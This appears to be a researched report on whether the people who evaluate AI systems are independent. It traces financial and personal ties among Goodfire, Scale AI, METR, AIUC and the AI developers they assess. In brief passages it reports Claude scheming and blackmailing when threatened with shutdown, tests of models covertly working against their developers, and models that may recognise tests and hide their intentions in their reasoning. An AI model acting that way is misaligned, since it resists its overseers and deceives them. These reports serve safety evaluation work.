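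For example, Goodfire's researchers might compare versions of a model saved at different points in training and find that a pattern linked to deceiving the person who grades the model's answers has grown stronger. They could look for the training examples responsible, OpenAI could remove them, and Goodfire could check whether the pattern weakens. Goodfire had already done something similar with Ai2's open models.

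The findings go first to OpenAI, whose researchers are the "primary audience" and will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on, but OpenAI's description does not include a safety claim that Goodfire will publicly confirm or reject.

Apollo Research and Transluce have agreed to something closer to an independent evaluation. Apollo will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

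Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It controls what its report says, subject to redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is taking no payment, and its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms give outsiders some way to tell whether OpenAI has shaped the result.

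Mowshowitz wrote that Goodfire's assignment "seems a lot like" contract work, though he welcomed the extra help for OpenAI. His description seems right. Goodfire is acting as a toolmaker and a contractor, and neither role is improper. But OpenAI gives Goodfire the same title, "embedded assessor", as three organisations that assess its safety work. A reader may therefore mistake a favourable finding from Goodfire for an independent verdict, when Goodfire may have helped to fix the model it describes.

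### Did anyone disclose a safeguard against Anthropic's influence?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods", along with a secure on-site environment and a process for settling disputes. Cooling-off periods usually restrict where a person can work, or on what, for some time after an assignment. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who come in and can screen them for conflicts.

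Screening individual researchers does not settle what a shareholder can learn or influence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical review of evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules, examines Goodfire's position. The public announcements establish that Anthropic invested in Goodfire and that Goodfire will work at OpenAI, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

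The rules under review were AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. If Anthropic still has its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them when evaluating OpenAI's models. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard would not forbid the evaluation because of the shares. Transluce has said it will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is already public, so it would be more useful for Goodfire to disclose what rights came with the shares and whether Anthropic can see anything from the OpenAI work.

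### Has Goodfire judged Anthropic's models?

Goodfire has criticised Claude in public, but only by repeating what Anthropic had already revealed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* mentions Anthropic's finding that Claude had learned to scheme and blackmail when threatened with shutdown. The post also discusses an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively.

Goodfire mentioned this embarrassing fact about Claude after Anthropic had invested, but that is weak evidence of independence. Anthropic had published the finding itself, and examples of models misbehaving help Goodfire explain why people need its tools. A better test would be whether Goodfire published its own damaging discovery about Claude that Anthropic would rather keep private.

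Goodfire's best-known technical work offers no such test. The company has studied Llama, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, Ai2's open models and several biological models. The developers of the first three publish their models' weights. A comparable study of Claude would require Anthropic's cooperation, which Anthropic could refuse whether or not it owned part of Goodfire.

### Why OpenAI's secrets may matter more

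When Goodfire studies an OpenAI model, Anthropic's stake would, if anything, give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. But OpenAI's researchers have access to the model and can check an exaggerated finding before acting on it.

Goodfire also has a much larger financial reason to please OpenAI than to please Anthropic. Its shareholders have seen that OpenAI might pay more than $5 billion for the company, and OpenAI could make another offer or give Goodfire more work. Anthropic's reported investment was $1 million. Bias in Goodfire's published findings on OpenAI is therefore more likely to come from its ties to OpenAI than from Anthropic's stake.

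OpenAI said that, depending on the task, its assessors could see confidential saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described this as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. If a lesson from such an assessment saved Anthropic 1% on training that cost $1 billion, the $10 million saving would be worth nearly half its stake in Goodfire at the $5 billion price.

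Such a lesson could reach Anthropic without anyone copying a file. A Goodfire researcher might learn at OpenAI that a certain kind of training data makes models deceptive, then avoid that data when helping another developer. Goodfire might also build what it learned into a product that Anthropic could buy. Confidentiality agreements can forbid researchers from sharing documents and specific results, but they are less effective at stopping them from using the judgement they gained.

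This risk would exist even if Anthropic owned no shares, because Goodfire wants to work with several developers. But the stake gives Goodfire an owner with a commercial interest in what it learns. If Anthropic's investment contract also gives it a right to company information, Anthropic would have a regular opportunity to ask questions. Information could also reach Anthropic through Menlo, whose director could see a summary of the OpenAI work in board papers and which has its own reasons to want Anthropic to succeed.

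OpenAI invited Goodfire in knowing that Anthropic had invested, since Goodfire had announced the investment in 2025. OpenAI had strong reason to protect its secrets, so it presumably thought the risk to them was manageable. Its decision is less reassuring about Goodfire's public findings, because OpenAI would not suffer if those were too favorable to it.

Some of the programme's restrictions probably help contain leaks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Wider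 access would let an assessor find problems that OpenAI had missed, but it would also expose Goodfire to more information that Anthropic would like to have.

Anthropic has said it will set up its own embedded programme. If it invited Goodfire to examine Claude and publish the results, Goodfire would be reporting on one of its owners, and leniency would become the main concern.

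## What happened when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI?

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which sold training data to most of the leading AI developers and also ranked their models. By comparison, Anthropic probably owns less than 1% of Goodfire, a much smaller company.

### Scale's two businesses

Scale started in 2016 and is best known for supplying data that people have written or labelled. A developer that wants its model to handle contract law better might pay Scale to find lawyers to write questions, draft good answers and mark the model's attempts. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, according to Verdict. About $150 million of that, or 17%, came from Google.

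In May 2024 Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) launched a set of public leaderboards. The first four covered writing code, working in Spanish, following detailed instructions and solving fifth-grade maths problems, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. They ranked 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Scale AI called itself a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs" in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024).

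Scale kept the test questions private so developers could not train their models on them. It also lists a model only if the developer is encountering the questions for the first time. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also prevents readers from repeating the test, so they have to trust Scale.

In February 2025, four months before the Meta deal, the US government's AI Safety Institute made Scale the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop reported that the two would develop the testing criteria together and that developers of any size could volunteer their models.

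### What Meta bought

Meta paid $14.3 billion, which valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. The shares carry no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale said it would use the money to pay existing shareholders and to fund its growth.

Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues to build "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but kept a seat on Scale's board. By December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). His board seat probably matters more than Meta's inability to vote its shares, because the executive in charge of Meta's AI chairs the company that ranks Meta's models.

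Scale said it would remain independent. It also said the agreement would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta (Fortune, 2025). Meta's spokesperson, quoted by CDO Magazine, confirmed the investment and Wang's new job but offered Scale's other customers no assurance about their data.

### Why customers left

Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google intended to cut ties and was already talking to Scale's competitors. According to Storyboard18, the worry was that working with Scale could expose a company's research priorities and plans to Meta. This explanation came from unnamed sources, not a public statement by Google.

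Microsoft was considering a similar move, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, indicated just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale, but by 19 June Fortune was reporting that OpenAI was phasing the work out. OpenAI had reportedly decided several months earlier to cut back, so its departure is weak evidence of how it viewed Meta's stake.

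Google had good reason to worry about leaks. If it orders thousands of difficult chemistry problems with worked solutions, anyone who sees the order learns what the next Gemini model is supposed to do better. Scale's Max Fenkell made a similar point in December 2026 when explaining why the company refuses to sell data to Chinese labs. He wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that the data used to train and test frontier models carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" (Fenkell, 2026). Meta is also a competitor, and it does not need voting rights in Scale to benefit from such information.

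None of the reported reasons concerned unfair tests, but that does not mean Google and OpenAI trusted the leaderboards. A developer that stops buying Scale's data cannot easily withdraw from its rankings, because Scale can test any model on sale. Both companies' models were still on Scale's leaderboards in late 2026.

The customers' reaction is also weak evidence of how customers would react to smaller stakes. Meta bought almost half of Scale and hired its chief executive, and Google could take its order to other data suppliers. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire and invited Goodfire in anyway, but Anthropic's stake was tiny and few other companies could do Goodfire's work.

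OODA Loop noted that Scale had lost notable customers and announced job cuts by September 2025. Scale has since turned towards selling AI applications to businesses. Its applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026).

In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs, though it said it was still investing in that work. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, so either Scale kept some of their business or the description is out of date. Meta is still a customer, and Scale probably depends on it more than before, since other large buyers have pulled back. An evaluator may likewise come to depend more on an investor's money if the investment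 drives away other customers.

### What became of the government role?

The US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements that let the government evaluate developers' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether Scale ever tested a model under the 2025 arrangement, or whether that arrangement still exists.

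Scale still wants to evaluate models for governments. It has argued that third-party evaluators should be "the backbone" of government testing, designing the evaluations, running them and delivering the findings. In 2025 it also signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on areas including model evaluation. If a government asked Scale whether a Meta model was safe to release, Scale would be assessing a model made by the company that owns 49% of it.

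### How do Meta's models rank?

Scale kept testing models after the deal. On 22 October 2026 Scale Labs, its research arm, listed 19 leaderboards. Anthropic's models led five of them, OpenAI's four and Google's three. Meta's models led at least five:

- **MCP Atlas**, on using software tools
- **HiL-Bench**, on knowing when to ask a person for help
- **PRBench Finance** and **PRBench Legal**, on professional questions
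- **DistressBench**, on supporting users in crisis

Meta's models took all three top places on DistressBench and on both PRBench boards. DistressBench matters most for safety. Scale Labs said when it launched the benchmark that October that it uses 718 clinician-written conversations about suicide and self-harm. Meta could cite the result as evidence that its chatbots treat vulnerable people well.

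Scale does not mention Meta's stake on its main leaderboard page or on the pages for MCP Atlas, HiL-Bench and PRBench Legal. A reader who sees Meta in first place would have to learn elsewhere that Meta owns nearly half of the company that runs the leaderboards.

Meta's lead is sometimes within the margin of error. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 79.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%, each with a margin of error of more than four points. The top two models on MCP Atlas were less than one point apart, also within the margin.

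Scale often uses models from companies other than Meta to mark answers, which limits the room for favouritism. An OpenAI model marks PRBench and a Google model marks MCP Atlas. HiL-Bench is an exception because Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judges whether an agent's request for help addresses information that is really missing from the task. Llama might find questions from Meta's newer models easier to recognise, though nobody has shown that it does. Outsiders could check, because Meta has published Llama's weights and Scale has released 200 of the 300 tasks.

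Scale's choices about how to run a test can also change scores, even when answers are graded fairly. On PRBench Legal, Scale Labs ran Claude Fable 5.1 at a higher effort setting than the newer Fable 5.2, and the older model scored 58.8 while the newer one scored 49.0. Effort cannot explain every odd result, since GPT-6.2 Astra ran at the higher setting and still scored below the much older GPT-5 Pro. But a reader cannot tell how much of the ranking is due to legal skill and how much to Scale's test setup.

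In April 2026 Scale changed how it scores MCP Atlas, upgrading the grading and replacing a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led the earlier results with 62.3%, scored 69.8% under the new method. That 7.5-point increase is more than twice the lead that Meta's Muse Spark then held over its nearest rival. The update date on the page is 8 April, the day Meta launched Muse Spark, which may mean only that Scale was adding the new model. Scale applied the new method to every model on the leaderboard, but a method change can still help some models more than others. An evaluator part-owned by a developer should ideally announce such changes before that developer's next release.

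### Did Meta's purchase change the rankings?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Scale's rankings before and after the deal. A simple comparison would mislead, because Meta's models improved so much. In December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked first on PRBench Legal with 61.2, while its old Llama 4 Maverick ranked last with 24.8.

The timing suggests that Meta rose mostly because its models improved. Scale launched PRBench about five months after the deal, and OpenAI's models held the top places on the benchmark's legal leaderboard into early 2026. Meta reached the top only after it released the Muse models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a separate benchmarking firm, gave Llama 4 Maverick 18 points on its general index and the first Muse Spark 52. That score placed Muse Spark among the five best models the firm had tested.

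Meta's models also do well on outside tests of professional work, but they don't always come first. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which tests legal work with documents and spreadsheets, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in October 2026 and Meta's models came second and third. Gemini 4 Argon was 22nd on Scale's legal leaderboard. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 fifth for professional tasks. These tests use different tasks from Scale's, so they cannot show that Scale's rankings are wrong.

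MCP Atlas allows a closer check. Scale has published 500 of its 1,000 tasks and kept the other 500 private. If Meta had somehow obtained the private tasks, its model should do unusually well on them. Scale Labs gives each model's score on the public half and on the full set, so the private score is twice the full score minus the public one:

| Model | Developer | Public half | Private half (calculated) | Difference |
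|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | 82.4% | 82.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.8% | 77.4% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 80.6% | 75.8% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 79.4% | 71.2% | −8.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 64.0% | 64.8% | +0.8 |

Of the 20 models with both scores, 19 did worse on the private half, by an average of about six points. Muse Spark had the smallest drop, but this could be luck. With 500 tasks in each half, chance can easily move the difference by two or three points either way, and one or two of the 20 models would probably be as far from the average as Muse Spark. Kimi K2.5, from a Chinese company with no stake in Scale, did slightly better on the private half. Other developers' models may also have been trained on some of the published tasks, which would raise their public scores.

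Muse Spark also came first on the public half, so its top place did not depend on tasks that only Scale could see. Scale could let an organisation with no ties to Meta run the private half and publish the scores.

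## What indirect financial ties connect evaluators to the companies they test?

Meta's stake in Scale AI is easy to discover. Other ties are harder to find because the AI company owns no part of the evaluator. A venture firm may own shares in both, or an employee of the AI company may have personally invested in the evaluator. A charity may also fund an evaluator from a fortune that includes shares in the AI company.

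### Venture firms that own shares in both

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is tiny, but two of Goodfire's seed investors, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, also own part of Anthropic. Lightspeed led Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025, and Anthropic (2026) listed the firm among the significant investors in a $65 billion round the following year.

Lightspeed also invested in LMArena, which ranks AI models by asking members of the public to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. LMArena announced $100 million of seed funding in May 2025. One of the lead investors was Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI. LMArena therefore ranks models from at least two companies that its investors partly own.

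Irregular, a security company, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and has done so for OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia already owned shares in OpenAI, and in May 2026 it and three other firms led Anthropic's $65 billion round.

An investor that owns shares in both an AI company and its evaluator has mixed incentives. Suppose a venture firm owns $3 billion of Anthropic's shares and $50 million of an evaluator's. A harsh report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the firm $30 million. If the evaluator softened the report and readers found out, the evaluator might become worthless, and the firm would lose $50 million. The firm would gain from taking that risk only if the harsh report would lower Anthropic's value by more than 1%, or if readers seemed unlikely to find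 out.

Sequoia has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Irregular compared their models, a report that hurt Anthropic might help OpenAI and partly offset Sequoia's loss. But if Irregular found a danger common to both companies' models, Sequoia could lose on both investments, since stricter regulation could hurt the whole industry.

An investor can influence an evaluator through a director on its board, as Menlo has at Goodfire, or through its decision whether to invest again. Startup employees often hold share options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. If a large investor declines to join the next funding round, other investors may offer less, which could reduce the value of the options held by an employee who wrote an unwelcome report.

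There is no public evidence that Lightspeed or Sequoia has tried to change a test result. LMArena also leaves less room for interference than most evaluators do, because users, not staff, choose the winner of each comparison. Staff still decide which models to include and how to turn the votes into a ranking.

### Who invested in AIUC?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a certifier because it created a safety and security standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for agents that meet it.

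AIUC announced $15 million of seed funding in July 2025. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, led the round through NFDG, the venture firm he ran with Daniel Gross. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the individual investors. AIUC did not say how much he contributed.

AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

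Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has invested in AIUC, a company co-founded by METR board member Dattani. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but that rule does not cover Mann's investment in AIUC. The tie may have no effect on METR's work, since a board member need not take part in individual assessments, and METR could keep Dattani out of any that concern Anthropic.

Mann also has only a modest financial interest in AIUC's decisions. Companies build many AI agents on Claude, so a lenient certificate could bring Anthropic some extra business. But one certificate would hardly change the value of Anthropic, where Mann presumably has far more money at stake. AIUC also has a reason to be careful, because insurers will not want to keep covering agents that pass its tests and then cause expensive accidents.

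Meta may also have a financial interest in AIUC. In June 2025, CNBC reported that Meta would hire Friedman and Gross and take a stake in NFDG. Friedman was already working at Meta when AIUC announced its funding, though he may have agreed to invest before joining the company.

The size and terms of Meta's stake in NFDG are not public. If Meta bought 30% of a fund that owned 20% of AIUC, it would have an indirect interest of 6%:

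0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

AIUC's shareholder list would still show only NFDG. A stake in the fund might give Meta little direct power over AIUC. Friedman's new job may matter more, because he led AIUC's funding round and then went to work for an AI developer. To track such ties, an evaluator would have to keep checking where its investors work after they invest.

### Does Anthropic stock pay for METR?

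In September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should embed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responded that METR was too small, had no power that Anthropic could not revoke, and was not independent. Part of the argument concerned money from Anthropic investors that passed through several charities.

The first links are well documented. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, donate through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple have supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, as Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* notes.

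In 2022, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. METR became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023, so these grants do not show who funds it now.

The disputed link is more recent. Gyges writes that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if the grant is real, it matters whether RAND itself chose METR or was carrying out someone else's decision.

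Kevin Bass (2026) made a stronger accusation in a post calling for a congressional investigation. He wrote that Good Ventures' Anthropic stock had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". The growth is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, which would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion before dilution. But the payroll claim is wrong on the public evidence, because METR has not accepted funding from AI companies.

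METR's funding page does not mention Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving or RAND. This does not rule out the $10 million grant, because the page gives no amounts and includes "many others" besides the donors it names. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing a full list of large grants.

The donors METR does name include other people and organisations with links to Anthropic's investors:

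- **Survival and Flourishing Fund:** Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, was the source of a 2025 grant to METR through this fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, an entry in an unofficial database. The grant was $120,000, plus up to $428,000 to match other donations.
- **Schmidt Sciences:** Eric Schmidt, who co-founded this charity, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round.
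- **Individuals from Jane Street:** Jane Street, a trading firm, was a significant investor in Anthropic's May 2026 round. METR does not name the individuals or say how much they gave.

These links are easier to document than the supposed route through RAND, but they don't show that METR depends on any one of these donors. METR also has donors with no obvious tie to Anthropic, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

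### How could a charity's shares affect an evaluator?

A fall in Anthropic's share price would have little effect on METR's funding. If Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic is worth $7.7 billion, which is Bass's figure, and a harsh METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, Good Ventures would lose $77 million. If it gave away 5% of its assets each year, its annual giving would fall by $3.85 million, spread over all the causes it supports. If METR indirectly received 1% of that giving, it would lose $38,500 a year.

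It would matter much more if a funder stopped supporting an evaluator. If the RAND grant is as Gyges describes, METR could lose $10 million at once. But Coefficient Giving's donors support AI safety work partly because they worry about dangerous AI, so they might welcome a well-founded warning about Claude. There is no public record of Coefficient Giving punishing an evaluator for criticising Anthropic.

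*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic become less able to call for restraints on it, even if the funder never asks them to keep quiet. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to respond that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities, and replies that the structure still matters. Those donors no longer profit personally from the shares, but grantees know that the charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

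That argument is strongest when one funder supplies a large part of an evaluator's budget. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and runs difficult tests such as FrontierMath, is a clearer case than METR. Its *Funders* page lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million, with the latest worth $22.7 million. Epoch AI mainly measures what models can do, so it has less occasion than METR to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. It also publishes the amounts and dates of its larger donations, so readers can judge the tie.

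METR's ties to Anthropic money could grow. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for donations made possible by Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. METR cannot accept money given "by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. But if an Anthropic employee gave money to Coefficient Giving and its staff chose to pass it on to METR, the rule might not prevent the donation, because the employee would not have directed it.

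### Free tokens and old friends

METR refuses cash from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge customers for each one. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that several companies provide free access even when METR is not evaluating their models.

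Gyges argues that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that accepting them therefore compromises METR's independence. METR has not published their value, but it calls them "significant". If it had to pay for them, it would have less money for staff. The tokens give METR little reason to favour Anthropic over the other four companies, but any of the five could make METR's work harder by withdrawing its tokens.

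Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has no reported equity in Anthropic. Its operational independence is less clear, because it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model.

Some of the ties are personal. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

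Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported a similar connection to OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, but that leaves open whether the couple knew during the investigation that he might be appointed.

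METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option".

METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a sensible test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many outsiders would probably trust METR less after reading about its staff's friendships and its free tokens, though reading its reports might restore some of that trust.

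In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, but listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. For instance, METR thought the models might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in their written reasoning, which would make their good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

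METR also asked whether training had put pressure on that written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might be untrue, and revised its report. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, as their confidentiality agreement required, but made no changes.

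This is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR works for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that seriously damaged the company, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. Based on the public evidence, METR's friendships and need for access are more concerning than Good Ventures' shares.

### Which money comes closest to the person writing the report?

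*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. This direct payment is a stronger tie than any of the indirect ones, because money can go from Anthropic to Accenture and then to the person writing the report. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

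| Rank | Route | Example | How it could affect the report's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared venture investor | Sequoia → Irregular → author | Through salary, share options and the next funding round |
| 2 | Private investment | Ben Mann → AIUC → author | Through salary, but the investor may have supplied only a small part of it |
| 3 | Philanthropy | Good Ventures → Coefficient Giving → RAND → METR → author (as Gyges alleges) | Through salary, if a grant ends |

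Shared venture investors rank first because they often provide much of a startup's funding and can affect the value of its employees' shares. Private investors can be just as close to the startup, and closer to the AI company, but a founder or employee who joins a large round usually contributes far less than the lead investor. A private investor who provided most of a small evaluator's funding would rank first instead.

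Philanthropy ranks last because the money passes through more organisations, each of which can make its own decisions, and because a nonprofit's staff have no shares in it. The order could be different for a particular evaluator. Coefficient Giving pays Epoch AI directly, and its $22.7 million grant probably covers more salaries there than Mann's investment does at AIUC.

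## What can an investor learn from a startup, and what can it block?

A shareholder's power to demand documents from a startup or block its decisions comes mostly from the contracts the shareholder signs when investing. Many US startups and investors adapt these from templates that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body, publishes for free. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* include a company charter, an investors' rights agreement, a voting agreement and an agreement on rights of first refusal. The two sides negotiate the details, so the templates indicate what investors usually get, but a particular investor may have more or less.

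### Accounts, budgets and visits

NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) gives most information rights only to "Major Investors", those who own at least a minimum number of shares, which the template leaves blank. If Goodfire set the minimum at 1% of its shares, Anthropic's estimated 0.44% stake would be too small to qualify.

A Major Investor receives:

- yearly accounts, within 180 days of the year's end
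- quarterly accounts and a breakdown of the company's shares and options, within 45 days
- monthly accounts within 30 days, if the two sides agree to include them
- the annual budget, once the board has approved it

Some investors negotiate broader rights, which may require the company to send any information they request about its finances, business or prospects, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. At an evaluation startup, the word "business" could cover almost any information the company has.

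A Major Investor can also visit the startup, examine its books and question its officers. The startup can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. An evaluator could use that exception to protect its test questions and its customers' results.

Smaller investors get much less. Once a quarter, they can ask for the breakdown of shares and options, which lets them calculate what percentage of the company they own.

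The template adds an investor's shares to those of its affiliates, including funds under the same management company. Menlo Ventures could therefore add the Anthology Fund's shares in Goodfire to its own when claiming a Major Investor's rights. Anthropic could not add the fund's shares to its direct stake, because it does not control Menlo.

### What Delaware law gives any shareholder

Most venture-backed US startups are Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, however small their stake, inspect certain company records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Investigating suspected mismanagement could qualify if the shareholder had some evidence of it, but looking for a competitor's secrets would not.

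Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. It now mainly covers formal records, such as the charter, recent annual accounts, board minutes and the papers that directors received when making decisions. The company can insist on confidentiality and remove passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose. Even so, an evaluator would be most likely to discuss an unreleased report in its board papers.

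Investors who sign the NVCA agreement give up this right until the company goes public. According to the template's drafting notes, the waiver will not work if it appears only in the charter or bylaws, so each investor has to agree to it. If an evaluation startup forgets the clause, a shareholder with 0.5% of the company could use this right to seek its board minutes.

### Board seats and observers

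A director votes on the company's major decisions and normally sees all its board papers. Delaware law also gives directors a much broader right to inspect company records than it gives shareholders. A startup usually gives a board seat to the lead investor in a round, as Goodfire did with Menlo, but an investor with under 1% of the company would not normally get one.

A board observer attends meetings and receives the same papers as directors but cannot vote. For an AI company that mainly wants information, an observer role could be nearly as useful as a board seat. It might be preferable, since an observer generally does not have a director's duty to act in the startup's interests.

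Observer rights are optional in the NVCA template. Even if they are granted, the company can exclude the observer or withhold papers to protect trade secrets, avoid competitive harm or keep its lawyers' advice confidential. It can also exclude the observer from a discussion solely about a subject on which the investor may have a conflict of interest. The drafting notes suggest considering further limits if the investor is "strategic", a term that would include an AI company investing in an evaluator.

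### Buying more shares and blocking decisions

The NVCA template gives Major Investors a pro rata right, which can let them increase their percentage ownership as well as maintain it. Suppose an AI company owns 4% of an evaluator that has 5 million shares and is about to issue 1 million more. The AI company can buy 4% of the new shares, or 40,000. If another Major Investor with 6% buys its full allocation and others with a combined 10% decline theirs, 100,000 shares are left over. The AI company can buy 40% of those, or another 40,000, because it holds 4% to the other buyer's 6%. It would then own 280,000 of 6 million shares, or 4.7%.

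Consent rights let investors block certain decisions. Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update* explains that these provisions are in the NVCA's model charter and require approval from the holders of preferred stock. In its guide for founders, VCBeast lists issuing new shares, taking on debt and selling the company as standard examples, and warns about investors who also want to approve senior hires or changes to the business model. A veto over changes to the business model would be dangerous for an evaluation startup, because it might let an investor stop one that makes tools from starting to publish independent assessments.

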